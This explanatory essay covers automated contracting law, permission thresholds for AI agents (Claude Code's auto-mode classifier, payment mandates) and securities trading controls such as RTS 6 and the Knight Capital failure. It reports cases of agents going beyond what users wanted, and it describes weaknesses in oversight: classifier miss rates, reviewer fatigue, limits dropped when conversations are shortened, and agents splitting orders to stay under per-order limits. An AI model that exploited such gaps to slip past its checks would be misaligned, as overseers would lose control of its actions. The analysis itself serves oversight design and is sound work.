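The majority had the better argument on certainty. The traders had chosen a system that gave them no final chance to reject a contract, and had not negotiated a right to review one afterwards. Undoing trades can also hurt outsiders. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal, although nobody argued that this prevented Quoine from reversing the trades. Mance's approach is stronger when nobody is at fault. He imagined a mouse eating through the cable to Quoine's pricing program, which would have produced the same absurd trades without anyone being careless.

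### Why the programmer test strains when software learns

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to need further development for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explores that problem. Every step towards the output of a deterministic program like the one in *Quoine* can be traced to a programmer's decision, whereas a non-deterministic program can produce different outputs from the same input.

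But determinism, strictly defined, is not quite the right dividing line, because a trained model that no longer changes can give exactly the same output every time even though nobody wrote the rule it follows. The Court of Appeal described B2C2's software both as repeating itself and as doing only what its programmer had told it to do. Both descriptions fit Boonen's code, but the court's reasoning depends on the software doing only what its programmer told it to do, and that description doesn't fit the trained model.

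Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model to maximise profit, and the model had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever other sellers disappeared. Nobody would have chosen that price, so the judges could not have examined anyone's reasons for choosing it. One engineer might have selected the data, another the measure of success and a third the limits on order size. None of them would have known about a future customer's mistake, so the defence would almost always fail. A company could therefore be better protected if it didn't understand its own software.

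Two academic critics of the trial decision, Low and Mik, had raised a similar concern about automated trading in general. If only the parties' knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the defence, because they would never know that a contract was being made. The Court of Appeal avoided this by looking back to what the programmer knew. For a learned system, it could still consider what the person running the system knew, since that person may have seen strange quotes for days and done nothing. Mance's test would need less adaptation, because it does not depend on how the software came to behave as it did.

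### Who is bound when nobody approved the act

All the judges in *Quoine* accepted that the two programs had made contracts between their users. The argument about knowledge concerned an exception to this. Most of the law on automated contracts also binds the user by default.

Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

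An electronic agent under these laws is a tool, despite its name. The official commentary on the 1999 Act assumed that such programs would stay within their preset programming. It also said that some might one day act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition to take this into account.

In July 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law that expressly covers learned systems. It published the law with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). In a December 2024 resolution, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider the model law when they write laws on electronic commerce. A model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

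The model law applies whether a system is deterministic or not. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in its formation. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An action can belong to the user even if they did not know about each step.

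These rules can seem harsh on the user, but requiring approval of every act would cause serious problems for the other party, who usually can't tell whether anyone checked an offer. If unchecked contracts were invalid, a dealer could let its software trade all night, keep the profitable deals in the morning and disown the rest. The user also chose to deploy the software and can limit what it may do, while the other party controls neither.

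UNCITRAL's model law includes an optional exception for unexpected actions by automated systems. The other party may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. This protects a shop whose software offers a car for one euro, since most buyers would realise the price was a mistake. The exception depends on the two parties' expectations, so it can apply even if nobody programmed the price.

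The exception might still not have helped Quoine. B2C2 discovered the trades only the next morning, so a court would have to decide whether knowledge gained afterwards counts. The parties can also agree to exclude the exception, and an exchange's rule that filled orders are irreversible might have that effect. Businesses that want a clearer answer can write one into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard wording for the European Law Institute, which had not approved the May 2026 version.

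An automated contract can still be unlawful if no person was involved. UNCITRAL's model law determines whose act an automated action is, but it leaves in place any consumer, financial or data protection rule that restricts automation or requires human oversight.

### What agency law can add

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as an estate agent negotiating for a seller. An agent's acts bind the person represented, called the principal, when they fall within the authority the principal has given. Apparent authority can also bind the principal. It arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. An agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal, and an agent who takes a secret commission breaches a duty of loyalty.

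An AI agent only partly fits the legal model of an agent. Its user gives it a task and some authority, and outsiders deal with it on that basis. But the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, published in 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, because a program is not a legal person. Nobody can sue a program or take back its commission, so the threats that discipline human agents don't work on it.

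Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent through software design. Much of their answer concerns APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. An airline's server accepts only certain kinds of request and can require a valid login and payment. A human agent told not to spend more than £500 can disobey and face the consequences later, but an AI agent whose payment service blocks larger amounts cannot complete the purchase. They argue that such controls can be stronger than the law's control over human agents.

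Desai and Riedl also discuss value alignment, which is training that steers a model away from harmful behaviour. They find that computer science has largely neglected the duty of loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train agents to be loyal and avoid such conflicts. For example, a shopping agent should not favour a seller that pays its developer. They also want agents to give explanations that help users prevent or correct mistakes.

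The argument is persuasive for limits that a computer can check, such as an amount or a list of permitted sellers, but weaker for judgement. Desai and Riedl cite a journalist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, and the shop's server presumably processed it as a valid order. An API also mainly protects whoever designed it, and a shop has little reason to reject an overpriced sale. Training may make bad purchases less likely but cannot rule them out, so the law still has to determine who pays for them.

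### When no person knew or intended

A user can be bound by a contract that no one knew about, but fraud, many crimes and the defence of mistake in *Quoine* depend on a state of mind. An automated system may produce the forbidden result without any human having the necessary knowledge or intent. Attributing the act to the user doesn't solve this, because the software had no intention to attribute with it.

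UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer it from how someone designed the system and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. The commission decided that legal requirements varied too much and left the matter to judges.

One reply is that liability can rest on how people deployed and supervised the system. Even if the dealer in the earlier example never intended its model to quote an absurd price, a court can ask whether the dealer tested the model in a market with no other sellers, capped its prices, watched its behaviour and stopped it once the quotes looked wrong. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Desai and Riedl discuss, describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They want the law to judge the use of these systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care.

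Lawmakers can also define some wrongs by their effect. The EU's market abuse rules, for example, prohibit orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore act against a program's spoofing without proving that anyone planned it. Many countries also require trading firms to test and limit their algorithms in advance, so a firm can breach its duty before any harm occurs.

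The reply is convincing for careless firms. But if a firm took every reasonable precaution and its system still caused harm, a negligence claim would fail, and the victim would bear the loss unless the law imposed liability without fault. Carelessness is also a different accusation from fraud and usually carries a lighter penalty. Whether anyone is morally to blame is a separate question.

Supervision also has to suit the kind of system. If a system follows fixed rules, a court can ask whether the programmer considered an empty market. If a model was trained once, the court needs evidence that it was tested under unusual conditions. A model that keeps adapting needs repeated checks and saved versions. For an agent that chooses its own steps, the most useful evidence may be which tools it had and when it had to stop and ask.

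## How a permission threshold works

A permission threshold is a preset limit beyond which an automated system must stop or get approval, possibly from a person. For example, a small company might let an AI agent spend up to $500 on each order of office supplies without asking.

Before acting, the agent proposes the action, such as paying a certain shop $620 for a printer, in a form that other software can read. The system then compares the proposal with the limit. It lets an order below the limit go ahead, and either rejects a larger one at once or holds it for a person to approve, refuse or change. It also logs the proposal, the limit that applied, the outcome and the name of anyone who decided.

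The check should be separate from the model that makes the proposals, because the model might misread an instruction such as "don't spend more than $500". In Claude Code, the program around the model enforces the permission rules, and Anthropic notes that instructions to the model affect only what it tries to do. Safin and Balta recommend "tool fencing", in which the tool itself rejects a forbidden request.

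Designers also have to decide what happens if the person doesn't answer. An order that waits for approval is at level 5 on the 1978 scale, and one that goes ahead unless somebody objects in time is at level 6. A server reviewing an action can also fail to return a verdict, and in that case Claude Code refuses the action.

The log lets the company estimate how often the agent makes mistakes and how often reviewers catch them. But someone has to re-examine a sample of approved orders, because a mistake the reviewer missed looks the same in the log as a correct order.

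### What a limit can measure

Money is the obvious thing to limit, but there are several others:

| Measure | The purchasing agent must ask if |
|---|---|
| Amount | an order costs more than $500 |
| Running total | this week's orders would exceed $2,000 |
| Reversibility | the shop doesn't accept returns |
| Destination | the shop isn't on an approved list |
| Novelty | it has never bought this kind of item before |
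| Its own uncertainty | it can't tell which ink cartridge fits the printer |

Software can easily check amounts and approved lists. Reversibility is harder to check, because somebody has to work out what an action will do. Designers can sometimes make an action easier to undo instead of limiting it. In one such method, which Safin and Balta call "write staging," the agent writes to a draft, and the official record changes only when someone commits it. For instance, the purchasing agent could add items to a basket all day, and the company could send the order at five o'clock.

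Under a novelty limit, a system requests permission for the first case of a kind and may never request it again. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code prompts the user the first time it tries to read a file outside the project folder, and the user can choose to have that answer cover all later reads.

Limits based on uncertainty depend on the system detecting when it might be wrong. Safin and Balta distinguish a "checkpoint", where the system always stops at a fixed step, from an "escalation", where it stops only if it determines that it should not continue alone. They describe a public body whose software sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. Its designers considered having an expert approve every email, but as the software became more accurate, they dropped that checkpoint and sent the expert only the documents it had sorted with low confidence. Safin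 and Balta give no error rates, so it is hard to judge the decision. If the software misreads a document with high confidence, no expert will see the document before it goes out.

### Where to put the limit

A simple rule, given here as the author's own illustration, is to review an action when the review saves more than it costs. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, and c the cost of a review. On average a review saves p × d × L, so it pays when

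p × d × L > c, which is the same as L > c / (p × d).

Suppose 1% of the agent's orders are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of those, and each review costs $4 in the reviewer's time. The limit is then $4 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $500. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the reviewer caught mistakes at that rate, the limit would rise to about $2,940.

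A worse reviewer should see fewer orders because each review prevents less loss. An unreviewed order for $2,900 carries an expected loss of $29, but the worse reviewer would remove only about $3.94 of that, and the review costs $4. The order is just as risky as before, so the company needs better reviewers or another safeguard.

The rule doesn't count the cost of reviewers sometimes refusing or delaying good orders, which belongs in c. It also doesn't account for losses much larger than the price, which can occur when the agent orders the wrong part for a machine and production stops.

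The rule also uses one value of p for every order. If the company can estimate p for each order, it should compare p × L with c / d, which is $5 with the better reviewer. A $100 order with a 10% chance of being wrong goes to the reviewer, because its expected loss is $10. A $400 order for the usual paper, with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, goes through without review, because its expected loss is $2. Destination, novelty and uncertainty mainly help estimate p, while amount and reversibility help estimate L.

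More seriously, d depends on the limit. A lower limit means more requests, and people may review each one less carefully as a result. The testers in Anthropic's study blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If d is 5%, the formula gives a limit of $8,000. So a company that chose $500 after watching a fresh reviewer could end up with a tired one whose reviews are worthwhile only for much larger orders.

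Extra requests can also make the important reviews worse. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 orders of $10,000 a day and catches 80% of the mistakes. The company lowers its limit, which adds 100 orders of $600 a day. By the formula, each new review gains 80 cents, or $80 a day in total. But if the extra work lowers d from 80% to 79%, the company loses $100 a day on the large orders. The best limit is therefore higher than the one the formula gives when d is fixed.

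One alternative is to ask for approval less often, but for more at a time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests for individual actions. Some of the rejected plans may have been harmless and the user just didn't like them, but the difference suggests that people give plans more thought.

### Approval in a coding agent

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the default until August 2026, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user sees the proposed action and can approve it, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again".

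For a command, that last choice creates a standing permission that also applies in later sessions on the same project. Users and organisations can also write their own rules. Claude Code first checks rules that refuse an action, then rules that require it to ask the user, then rules that allow the action. A broad refusal therefore overrides a narrower permission.

Standing permissions cut the number of prompts, but they can cover far more than the user had in mind. A rule that allows every Python command allows almost anything a program can do, including deleting files. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed practically any command.

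Anthropic calls the automated checks that have since become the default "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, newer versions start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, although organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. In auto mode a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. An action normally goes through these steps:

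1. If a rule covers the action, Claude Code follows the rule. It suspends very broad permissions, such as the one for every Python command, while auto mode is on.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead with a few exceptions.
3. The classifier reviews almost everything else and either allows or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.

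The classifier's limits mostly depend on whether an action can be undone and where it sends data. By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and sending sensitive data outside the project. It lets Claude delete jobs it created earlier in the session, but not irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. For most actions beyond these limits, the classifier refuses and Claude tries again, whereas Manual mode would have asked the user.

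The user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not let Claude overwrite the history of a shared code branch, because the user hasn't said which branch. The permission usually covers one action. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

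It is hard to tell what a user has agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the test had only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

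In the same test, interrupting less meant missing more of the 52 actions. A quick first stage missed 6.6% of them but also flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic added a slower second stage to recheck flagged actions, which reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%.

Even with those misses, software checks are worthwhile for far more actions than human checks are. If a software check costs one cent and catches 83% of mistakes, and 1% of actions are wrong, the formula gives a limit of about $1.20.

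If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change either limit. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which the user can often supply. If nobody is available to ask during an unattended run, Claude continues without the blocked action.

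Auto mode also reduces human involvement by encouraging Claude to keep working rather than stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Spending limits for agents that pay

Payments are easier to limit than computer commands because each payment has an amount and a payee. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google started, the customer can either review and approve the finished order or approve limits in advance and let the agent complete any purchase that fits them.

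AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a customer can sign, including a range of amounts, permitted payees, permitted dates, how often the agent may pay, and a total budget. In its example, the customer allows up to $200 at one named shop for one hour, and 13 seconds later the agent signs a payment of $199. The company holding the card details must check that the payment fits the limits before releasing those details. A signed receipt then records whether the payment succeeded, and the parties can use it as evidence in a dispute.

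AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do the checking and bars AI models from running the screen on which the customer approves the limits. But the shopping agent drafts those limits. If it proposes $2,000 for a $200 purchase and the customer approves without reading, every later check will enforce the $2,000 limit.

The card networks have built similar controls. Visa offers spending limits for payments that agents initiate and issues card credentials specific to one agent. The customer can also confirm an instruction to the agent with a passkey, a login method that typically uses a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN. Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkey standards, Verifiable Intent combines the customer's identity, the instructions and the resulting transaction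 in one tamper-resistant record. The trade publication PPC Land reports that a shop can use this record to judge whether a purchase within preset limits needs further confirmation, so the shop can apply its own threshold.

In the EU and the UK, the law also requires the customer to take part. Payment companies must apply "strong customer authentication" when a customer initiates an electronic payment, as Freshfields (2026) explains. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* says this requires at least two independent elements from three categories: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

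For online payments, the authentication must also relate to a specific amount and payee. This requirement is easy to apply when the customer approves a finished order, but harder when the customer approves "up to $200" and the agent settles the price later, even if the customer approved the limit with a fingerprint.

Subscriptions often use merchant-initiated transactions, in which a shop charges the customer under an earlier agreement. The customer must authenticate when setting up the agreement but not for each later charge. The law firm Ashurst expects authentication to be necessary both when an agent initiates a payment and when it sets up such an agreement, so an agent's developer may not be able to avoid authentication by using these transactions.

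The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would limit this route. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, concludes that a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request would not count as merchant-initiated under the text from the Council, which represents the member states. A payment under a standing agreement between the customer and the shop still could. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Under the EU's legislative procedure, the text then returns to the European Parliament. Radiocor's *Ue* (2026) reports that the regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, which means not before 2028.

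Ashurst also considers it unclear who pays if an agent exceeds its limits or misinterprets its instructions. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

An agent with a $500 limit per order can place 100 orders of $499 and spend $49,900 without asking for approval. It may do this without trying to evade the limit, for example if it is told to furnish an office and buys one chair at a time, or if a fault makes it repeat an order whenever the confirmation fails to arrive.

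A cumulative limit prevents this. AP2 adds each new payment to everything the agent has already spent under the same authorisation, and the payment fails if the total exceeds the budget. If the budget is $1,000 and the agent has spent $850, a $200 payment fails, even though it would have been allowed as the first payment.

EU authentication rules already combine the two kinds of limit. A payment company may skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30, but only if the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication add up to no more than €100, or there have been no more than five of them. The company chooses whether to apply the €100 limit or the five-payment limit.

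How the period is defined also matters. If a daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. A limit on total spending in any 24-hour period prevents this.

Someone also has to track the agent's total spending, because a shop knows only about its own sales and a card issuer doesn't see what the agent spends on another company's card. EMVCo (2026), the body that writes technical standards for card payments, has published a draft framework for a shared record of what the customer authorised, which shops, card issuers and others could consult before, during and after a payment. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September 2026, so in most cases the shared record is still a proposal.

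The total an agent is allowed to spend can grow without anyone raising a budget. At the payments company Dakota, each payee can have a separate budget, so adding a payee lets the agent spend more. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the rule also caps the overall amount or number of payments. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

The same reasoning applies to actions that don't involve money. An agent allowed to delete one customer record without approval can empty a database one record at a time unless the system counts the deletions.

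### Who may change a limit

A threshold gives little protection if the agent can raise it. Claude Code's classifier blocks Claude from using the program's controls to change its own permissions. A user can also set a limit in conversation, for instance by telling Claude to wait for a review before releasing a new version. That limit stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message, even if Claude concludes that the review has happened. But the classifier finds such limits by rereading the conversation, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold.

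A limit gives the people it slows down a reason to loosen it. An organisation's administrator can therefore set rules for Claude Code that individual users cannot override. Securities firms similarly distinguish hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which they can.

It makes sense to require more authority to loosen a limit than to tighten it, because a limit that is too strict mostly causes delay, while one that is too loose can allow the loss it was meant to prevent. Claude Code applies this to the settings that come with a software project. Rules that refuse actions or require asking first take effect immediately, but rules that allow actions take effect only after the user agrees to trust the project. Dakota always lets an authorised person remove a payee, since that can only reduce what the agent may spend.

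A user may still be able to override a rule that restricts the agent. On a personal computer without administrator-managed settings or a business login, an add-on the user has installed can approve an action that a Claude Code rule blocks. An employer that wants the rule to apply to its staff has to control those settings itself.

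## Permission thresholds in securities trading

The law requires securities trading firms to set limits in advance on the orders their programs place, and to prevent traders from lifting the most important limits at will. These limits matter because nobody could approve each order individually.

If a market-making program sends or changes 100 orders a second and a person needs three seconds to read and approve each one, the firm needs 300 people approving without a break. The delay would also defeat the purpose of changing an offer when prices move, because faster traders could deal at the old price while the change waits for approval.

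Professional trading without computer algorithms has become an exception, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator. The EU rules therefore have people set limits before a trading program starts and watch it while it runs, with a kill function they can use to cancel its outstanding orders. People supervise ordinary orders (on the loop) and approve individual orders (in the loop) only in a few exceptional cases.

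### One order under the EU rules

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that use algorithmic trading to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits and controls against erroneous orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details.

Suppose an asset manager asks a broker to buy 200,000 shares priced at about €10. The broker's program splits this €2 million "parent order" into 400 "child orders" of 500 shares and spreads them over the afternoon. These numbers are illustrative, because RTS 6 leaves each firm to choose its own.

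The first human approval required is for deploying the program, and it must come from someone chosen by senior management. The firm must also test the program away from the live market before deployment. It sets limits on how many different securities the program may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may hold, and how many trading venues it may use.

Each child order must then pass a set of automatic controls before it reaches the exchange:

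| Control | What it does | What it would stop here |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside set prices | An offer to pay €100 a share |
| Maximum value | Keeps out orders worth an unusually large amount | An order above €50,000 |
| Maximum volume | Keeps out orders for an unusually large number of shares | An order for more than 5,000 shares |
| Message limit | Stops an excessive number of new, changed and cancelled orders | A fault that places and cancels the same order 1,000 times a second |
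| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions | A program still buying after 500 child orders |

A working price collar would have blocked trades like those in *Quoine v B2C2*, which were made at about 250 times the market rate. The limits on value and volume catch different mistakes. A €50,000 limit alone would allow an order for five million shares at one cent each, while a 5,000-share limit alone would allow a €5 million order for shares priced at €1,000 each.

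Once the throttle has disabled the system, trading resumes only when a designated member of staff turns the system back on.

RTS 6 also requires the firm to count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. The firm must block orders that would compromise its own risk limits, and orders for securities that the trader doesn't have permission to trade. Exchanges and other trading venues provide a second layer of controls. The UK version of the rules for venues, the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, requires them to run price collars and limits on value and volume too. ESMA tells firms not to rely solely on the venue's controls.

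RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. This resembles the approval step for a purchasing agent that has exceeded its spending limit, except that the firm isn't supposed to use the override routinely.

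While the program trades, the trader in charge of it and a risk function that does not report to that trader must both monitor it in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for the risk role. An IT department does not qualify either, because it lacks the power and tools to challenge a trader.

The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. A program sending 100 orders a second could send 500 more in that time, before anyone has read the alert. Monitoring can therefore limit the damage from a fault, but the automatic controls have to prevent the first bad orders.

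Finally, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all venues. To use this kill function selectively, it needs to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The kill function can't reverse completed trades. If the program has wrongly bought 150,000 shares and has three orders waiting, the firm can cancel the three orders but still owns the shares. RTS 6 also requires firms to plan how to shut a program down without disrupting the market, and how to manage any remaining positions.

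These requirements have changed little. A late-2024 copy of Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* lists no known changes to the main order controls, and ESMA's February 2026 briefing still describes the same controls. Since January 2025, Article 17 has also referred to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms' computer systems. The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

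### What a trader's approval changes

Some firms require a trader to authorise each order or batch of orders before the program sends it. Such a firm might argue that it isn't engaged in algorithmic trading, because MiFID II's definition refers to trading with "limited or no human intervention".

ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a program has determined an order's timing, price or quantity, or whether to place it at all, even if a trader signs off on the order by, for example, clicking "approve". ESMA would exclude systems that only route orders or process them without setting any trading parameter. It also excludes a program that only tells a trader about an opportunity, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade. A trader who reads such an alert and types in an order is therefore trading manually.

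Human approval does not necessarily remove the risks that the rules on algorithmic trading address. ESMA traces these risks to the parameters that the computer sets, and approving an order does not correct a wrong price. A trader who approves 400 child orders in one batch has probably not checked each of them.

ESMA's interpretation gives the words "limited or no human intervention" little effect. Trading would still count as algorithmic if the program chose the quantity, even if a trader studied every order and often changed the price. ESMA (2026) described the briefing as non-binding when publishing it, so a court could interpret the definition more narrowly. The classification makes less practical difference because ESMA also expects firms that trade without algorithms to have controls against erroneous orders, though not necessarily every control in RTS 6.

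European data protection law treats human involvement differently, since a real human decision can take a case outside its restriction on solely automated decisions.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

RTS 6 requires firms to block orders that exceed their limits, but does not use the terms "hard block" and "soft block". ESMA explains in its briefing how it expects firms to use each type of block.

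A hard block stops the order, and neither the trader nor the trading desk can override it. If either can, ESMA doesn't count it as a hard block, whatever the firm calls it. Firms must have hard blocks. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader that an order is approaching a limit, but the trader may override it. Soft blocks are optional, although ESMA strongly recommends them. In the example, an order for €35,000 might trigger a warning, while a hard block would stop an order for €60,000.

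Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the controls together, with support from IT. Traders know the market and what the business needs, risk managers know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the legal limits. A firm that buys its trading software remains responsible for the controls and should help calibrate them.

According to ESMA, traders should not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without first thoroughly reviewing the limit itself. Risk management and compliance should take part in any change to the limit. This strictness is justified because a trader who has mistyped an order usually believes it is correct, so asking them to confirm it is a weak test. The trader may also be in a hurry or stand to gain from the trade, and a colleague at the next desk may agree without looking closely. Under the RTS 6 exception for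 blocked orders, risk management and a designated individual make the decision rather than the trader.

Soft blocks are more useful if they are hard to dismiss without thinking. ESMA recommends making the trader do something active, such as entering the order details again. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the staff who monitor trading. A firm may let its traders calibrate their own soft blocks if it trains them to do so.

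A trader can get around either kind of block by splitting an order, for example by entering two €40,000 orders after an €80,000 order is blocked. ESMA says that a hard block should prevent this. But programs also split orders for legitimate reasons, usually to avoid moving the price, so firms can't just forbid splitting.

ESMA's approach is to check the parent order, each child order and the running total. Suppose somebody types an extra zero and the parent order becomes €20 million. The program would split it into 4,000 child orders of €5,000, each of which looks normal, but a limit on the parent order would catch the mistake. Or suppose the parent order is correct, but a fault makes the program keep buying after it has bought all 200,000 shares. The parent order and every child order would pass, and only a check on the running total would catch the problem. The first kind of failure has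 happened at Citigroup and the second at Knight Capital.

### Trading programs that learn

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so the same controls apply to a fixed formula and a trained model. ESMA notes that some firms use methods such as reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often with no human intervention.

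Automatic limits work even if nobody can explain why a trading model chose an order. A price collar, for example, only checks whether the order's price is within a permitted range. Limits are less help against a program that has learned to manipulate the market through orders of ordinary size and price. RTS 6 deals with this through a separate surveillance system that looks for signs of manipulation, but its alerts may not arrive until the next trading day.

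Firms must test an algorithm again after a material change, but learning also makes it harder to tell when one has occurred. ESMA suggests that retraining a machine-learning component may count as a material change, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to one that nobody has tested. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and ESMA takes this to mean that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

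ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, although the list of such uses is reviewed annually. The Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems therefore don't apply to a model just because it is used for trading. A system intended to interact directly with people may still have to meet transparency requirements.

### Other places to put the threshold

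The main US rule depends on who has access to the market, regardless of whether an algorithm or a person produced the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this rule, Rule 15c3-5 or the Market Access Rule, in 2010, after some brokers had let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks.

The rule requires a broker with market access to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also reject orders with abnormal prices or sizes, and orders that appear to be duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, so a customer can't raise its own limit. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

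This approach avoids the argument about a trader's signature, because it also covers manual orders. It is less specific than RTS 6, since it doesn't expressly require a kill function or an alert within five seconds. This gives brokers more room to choose suitable controls, but also inadequate ones.

In India, individual investors who write their own trading programs have to register a program with the exchange, through a broker, only if it exceeds a set number of orders per second, which the exchanges initially set at ten. The country's securities regulator, SEBI, set out the framework in a February 2025 circular, and it applied fully from April 2026 after delays.

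The speed threshold spares hobbyists with slow programs from registering, but speed is a rough measure of risk. A program that sends nine orders a second can send 32,400 in an hour without crossing the threshold, and an order that commits someone's entire savings counts as only one order. The threshold only determines which programs must be registered, so brokers still need other limits to stop a bad order.

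### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a large US broker, used an automated router to split customers' orders and send them to trading venues. In late July 2012, it began installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The SEC's October 2013 order describes what went wrong.

A technician failed to copy the new code to one of Knight's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders carrying that flag activated it on that server. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg. The server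 therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

Over about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders into the market. These orders resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

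Knight had limits, but they weren't connected to anything that could stop these orders. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but it didn't automatically stop the router from trading. A price control didn't cover orders received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction, including the 212. The router also didn't compare its child orders with the size of the parent orders, which is the cumulative check that ESMA now expects.

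Staff had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to the router and an error involving Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, Knight relied on people to monitor its positions on a screen that raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account limits.

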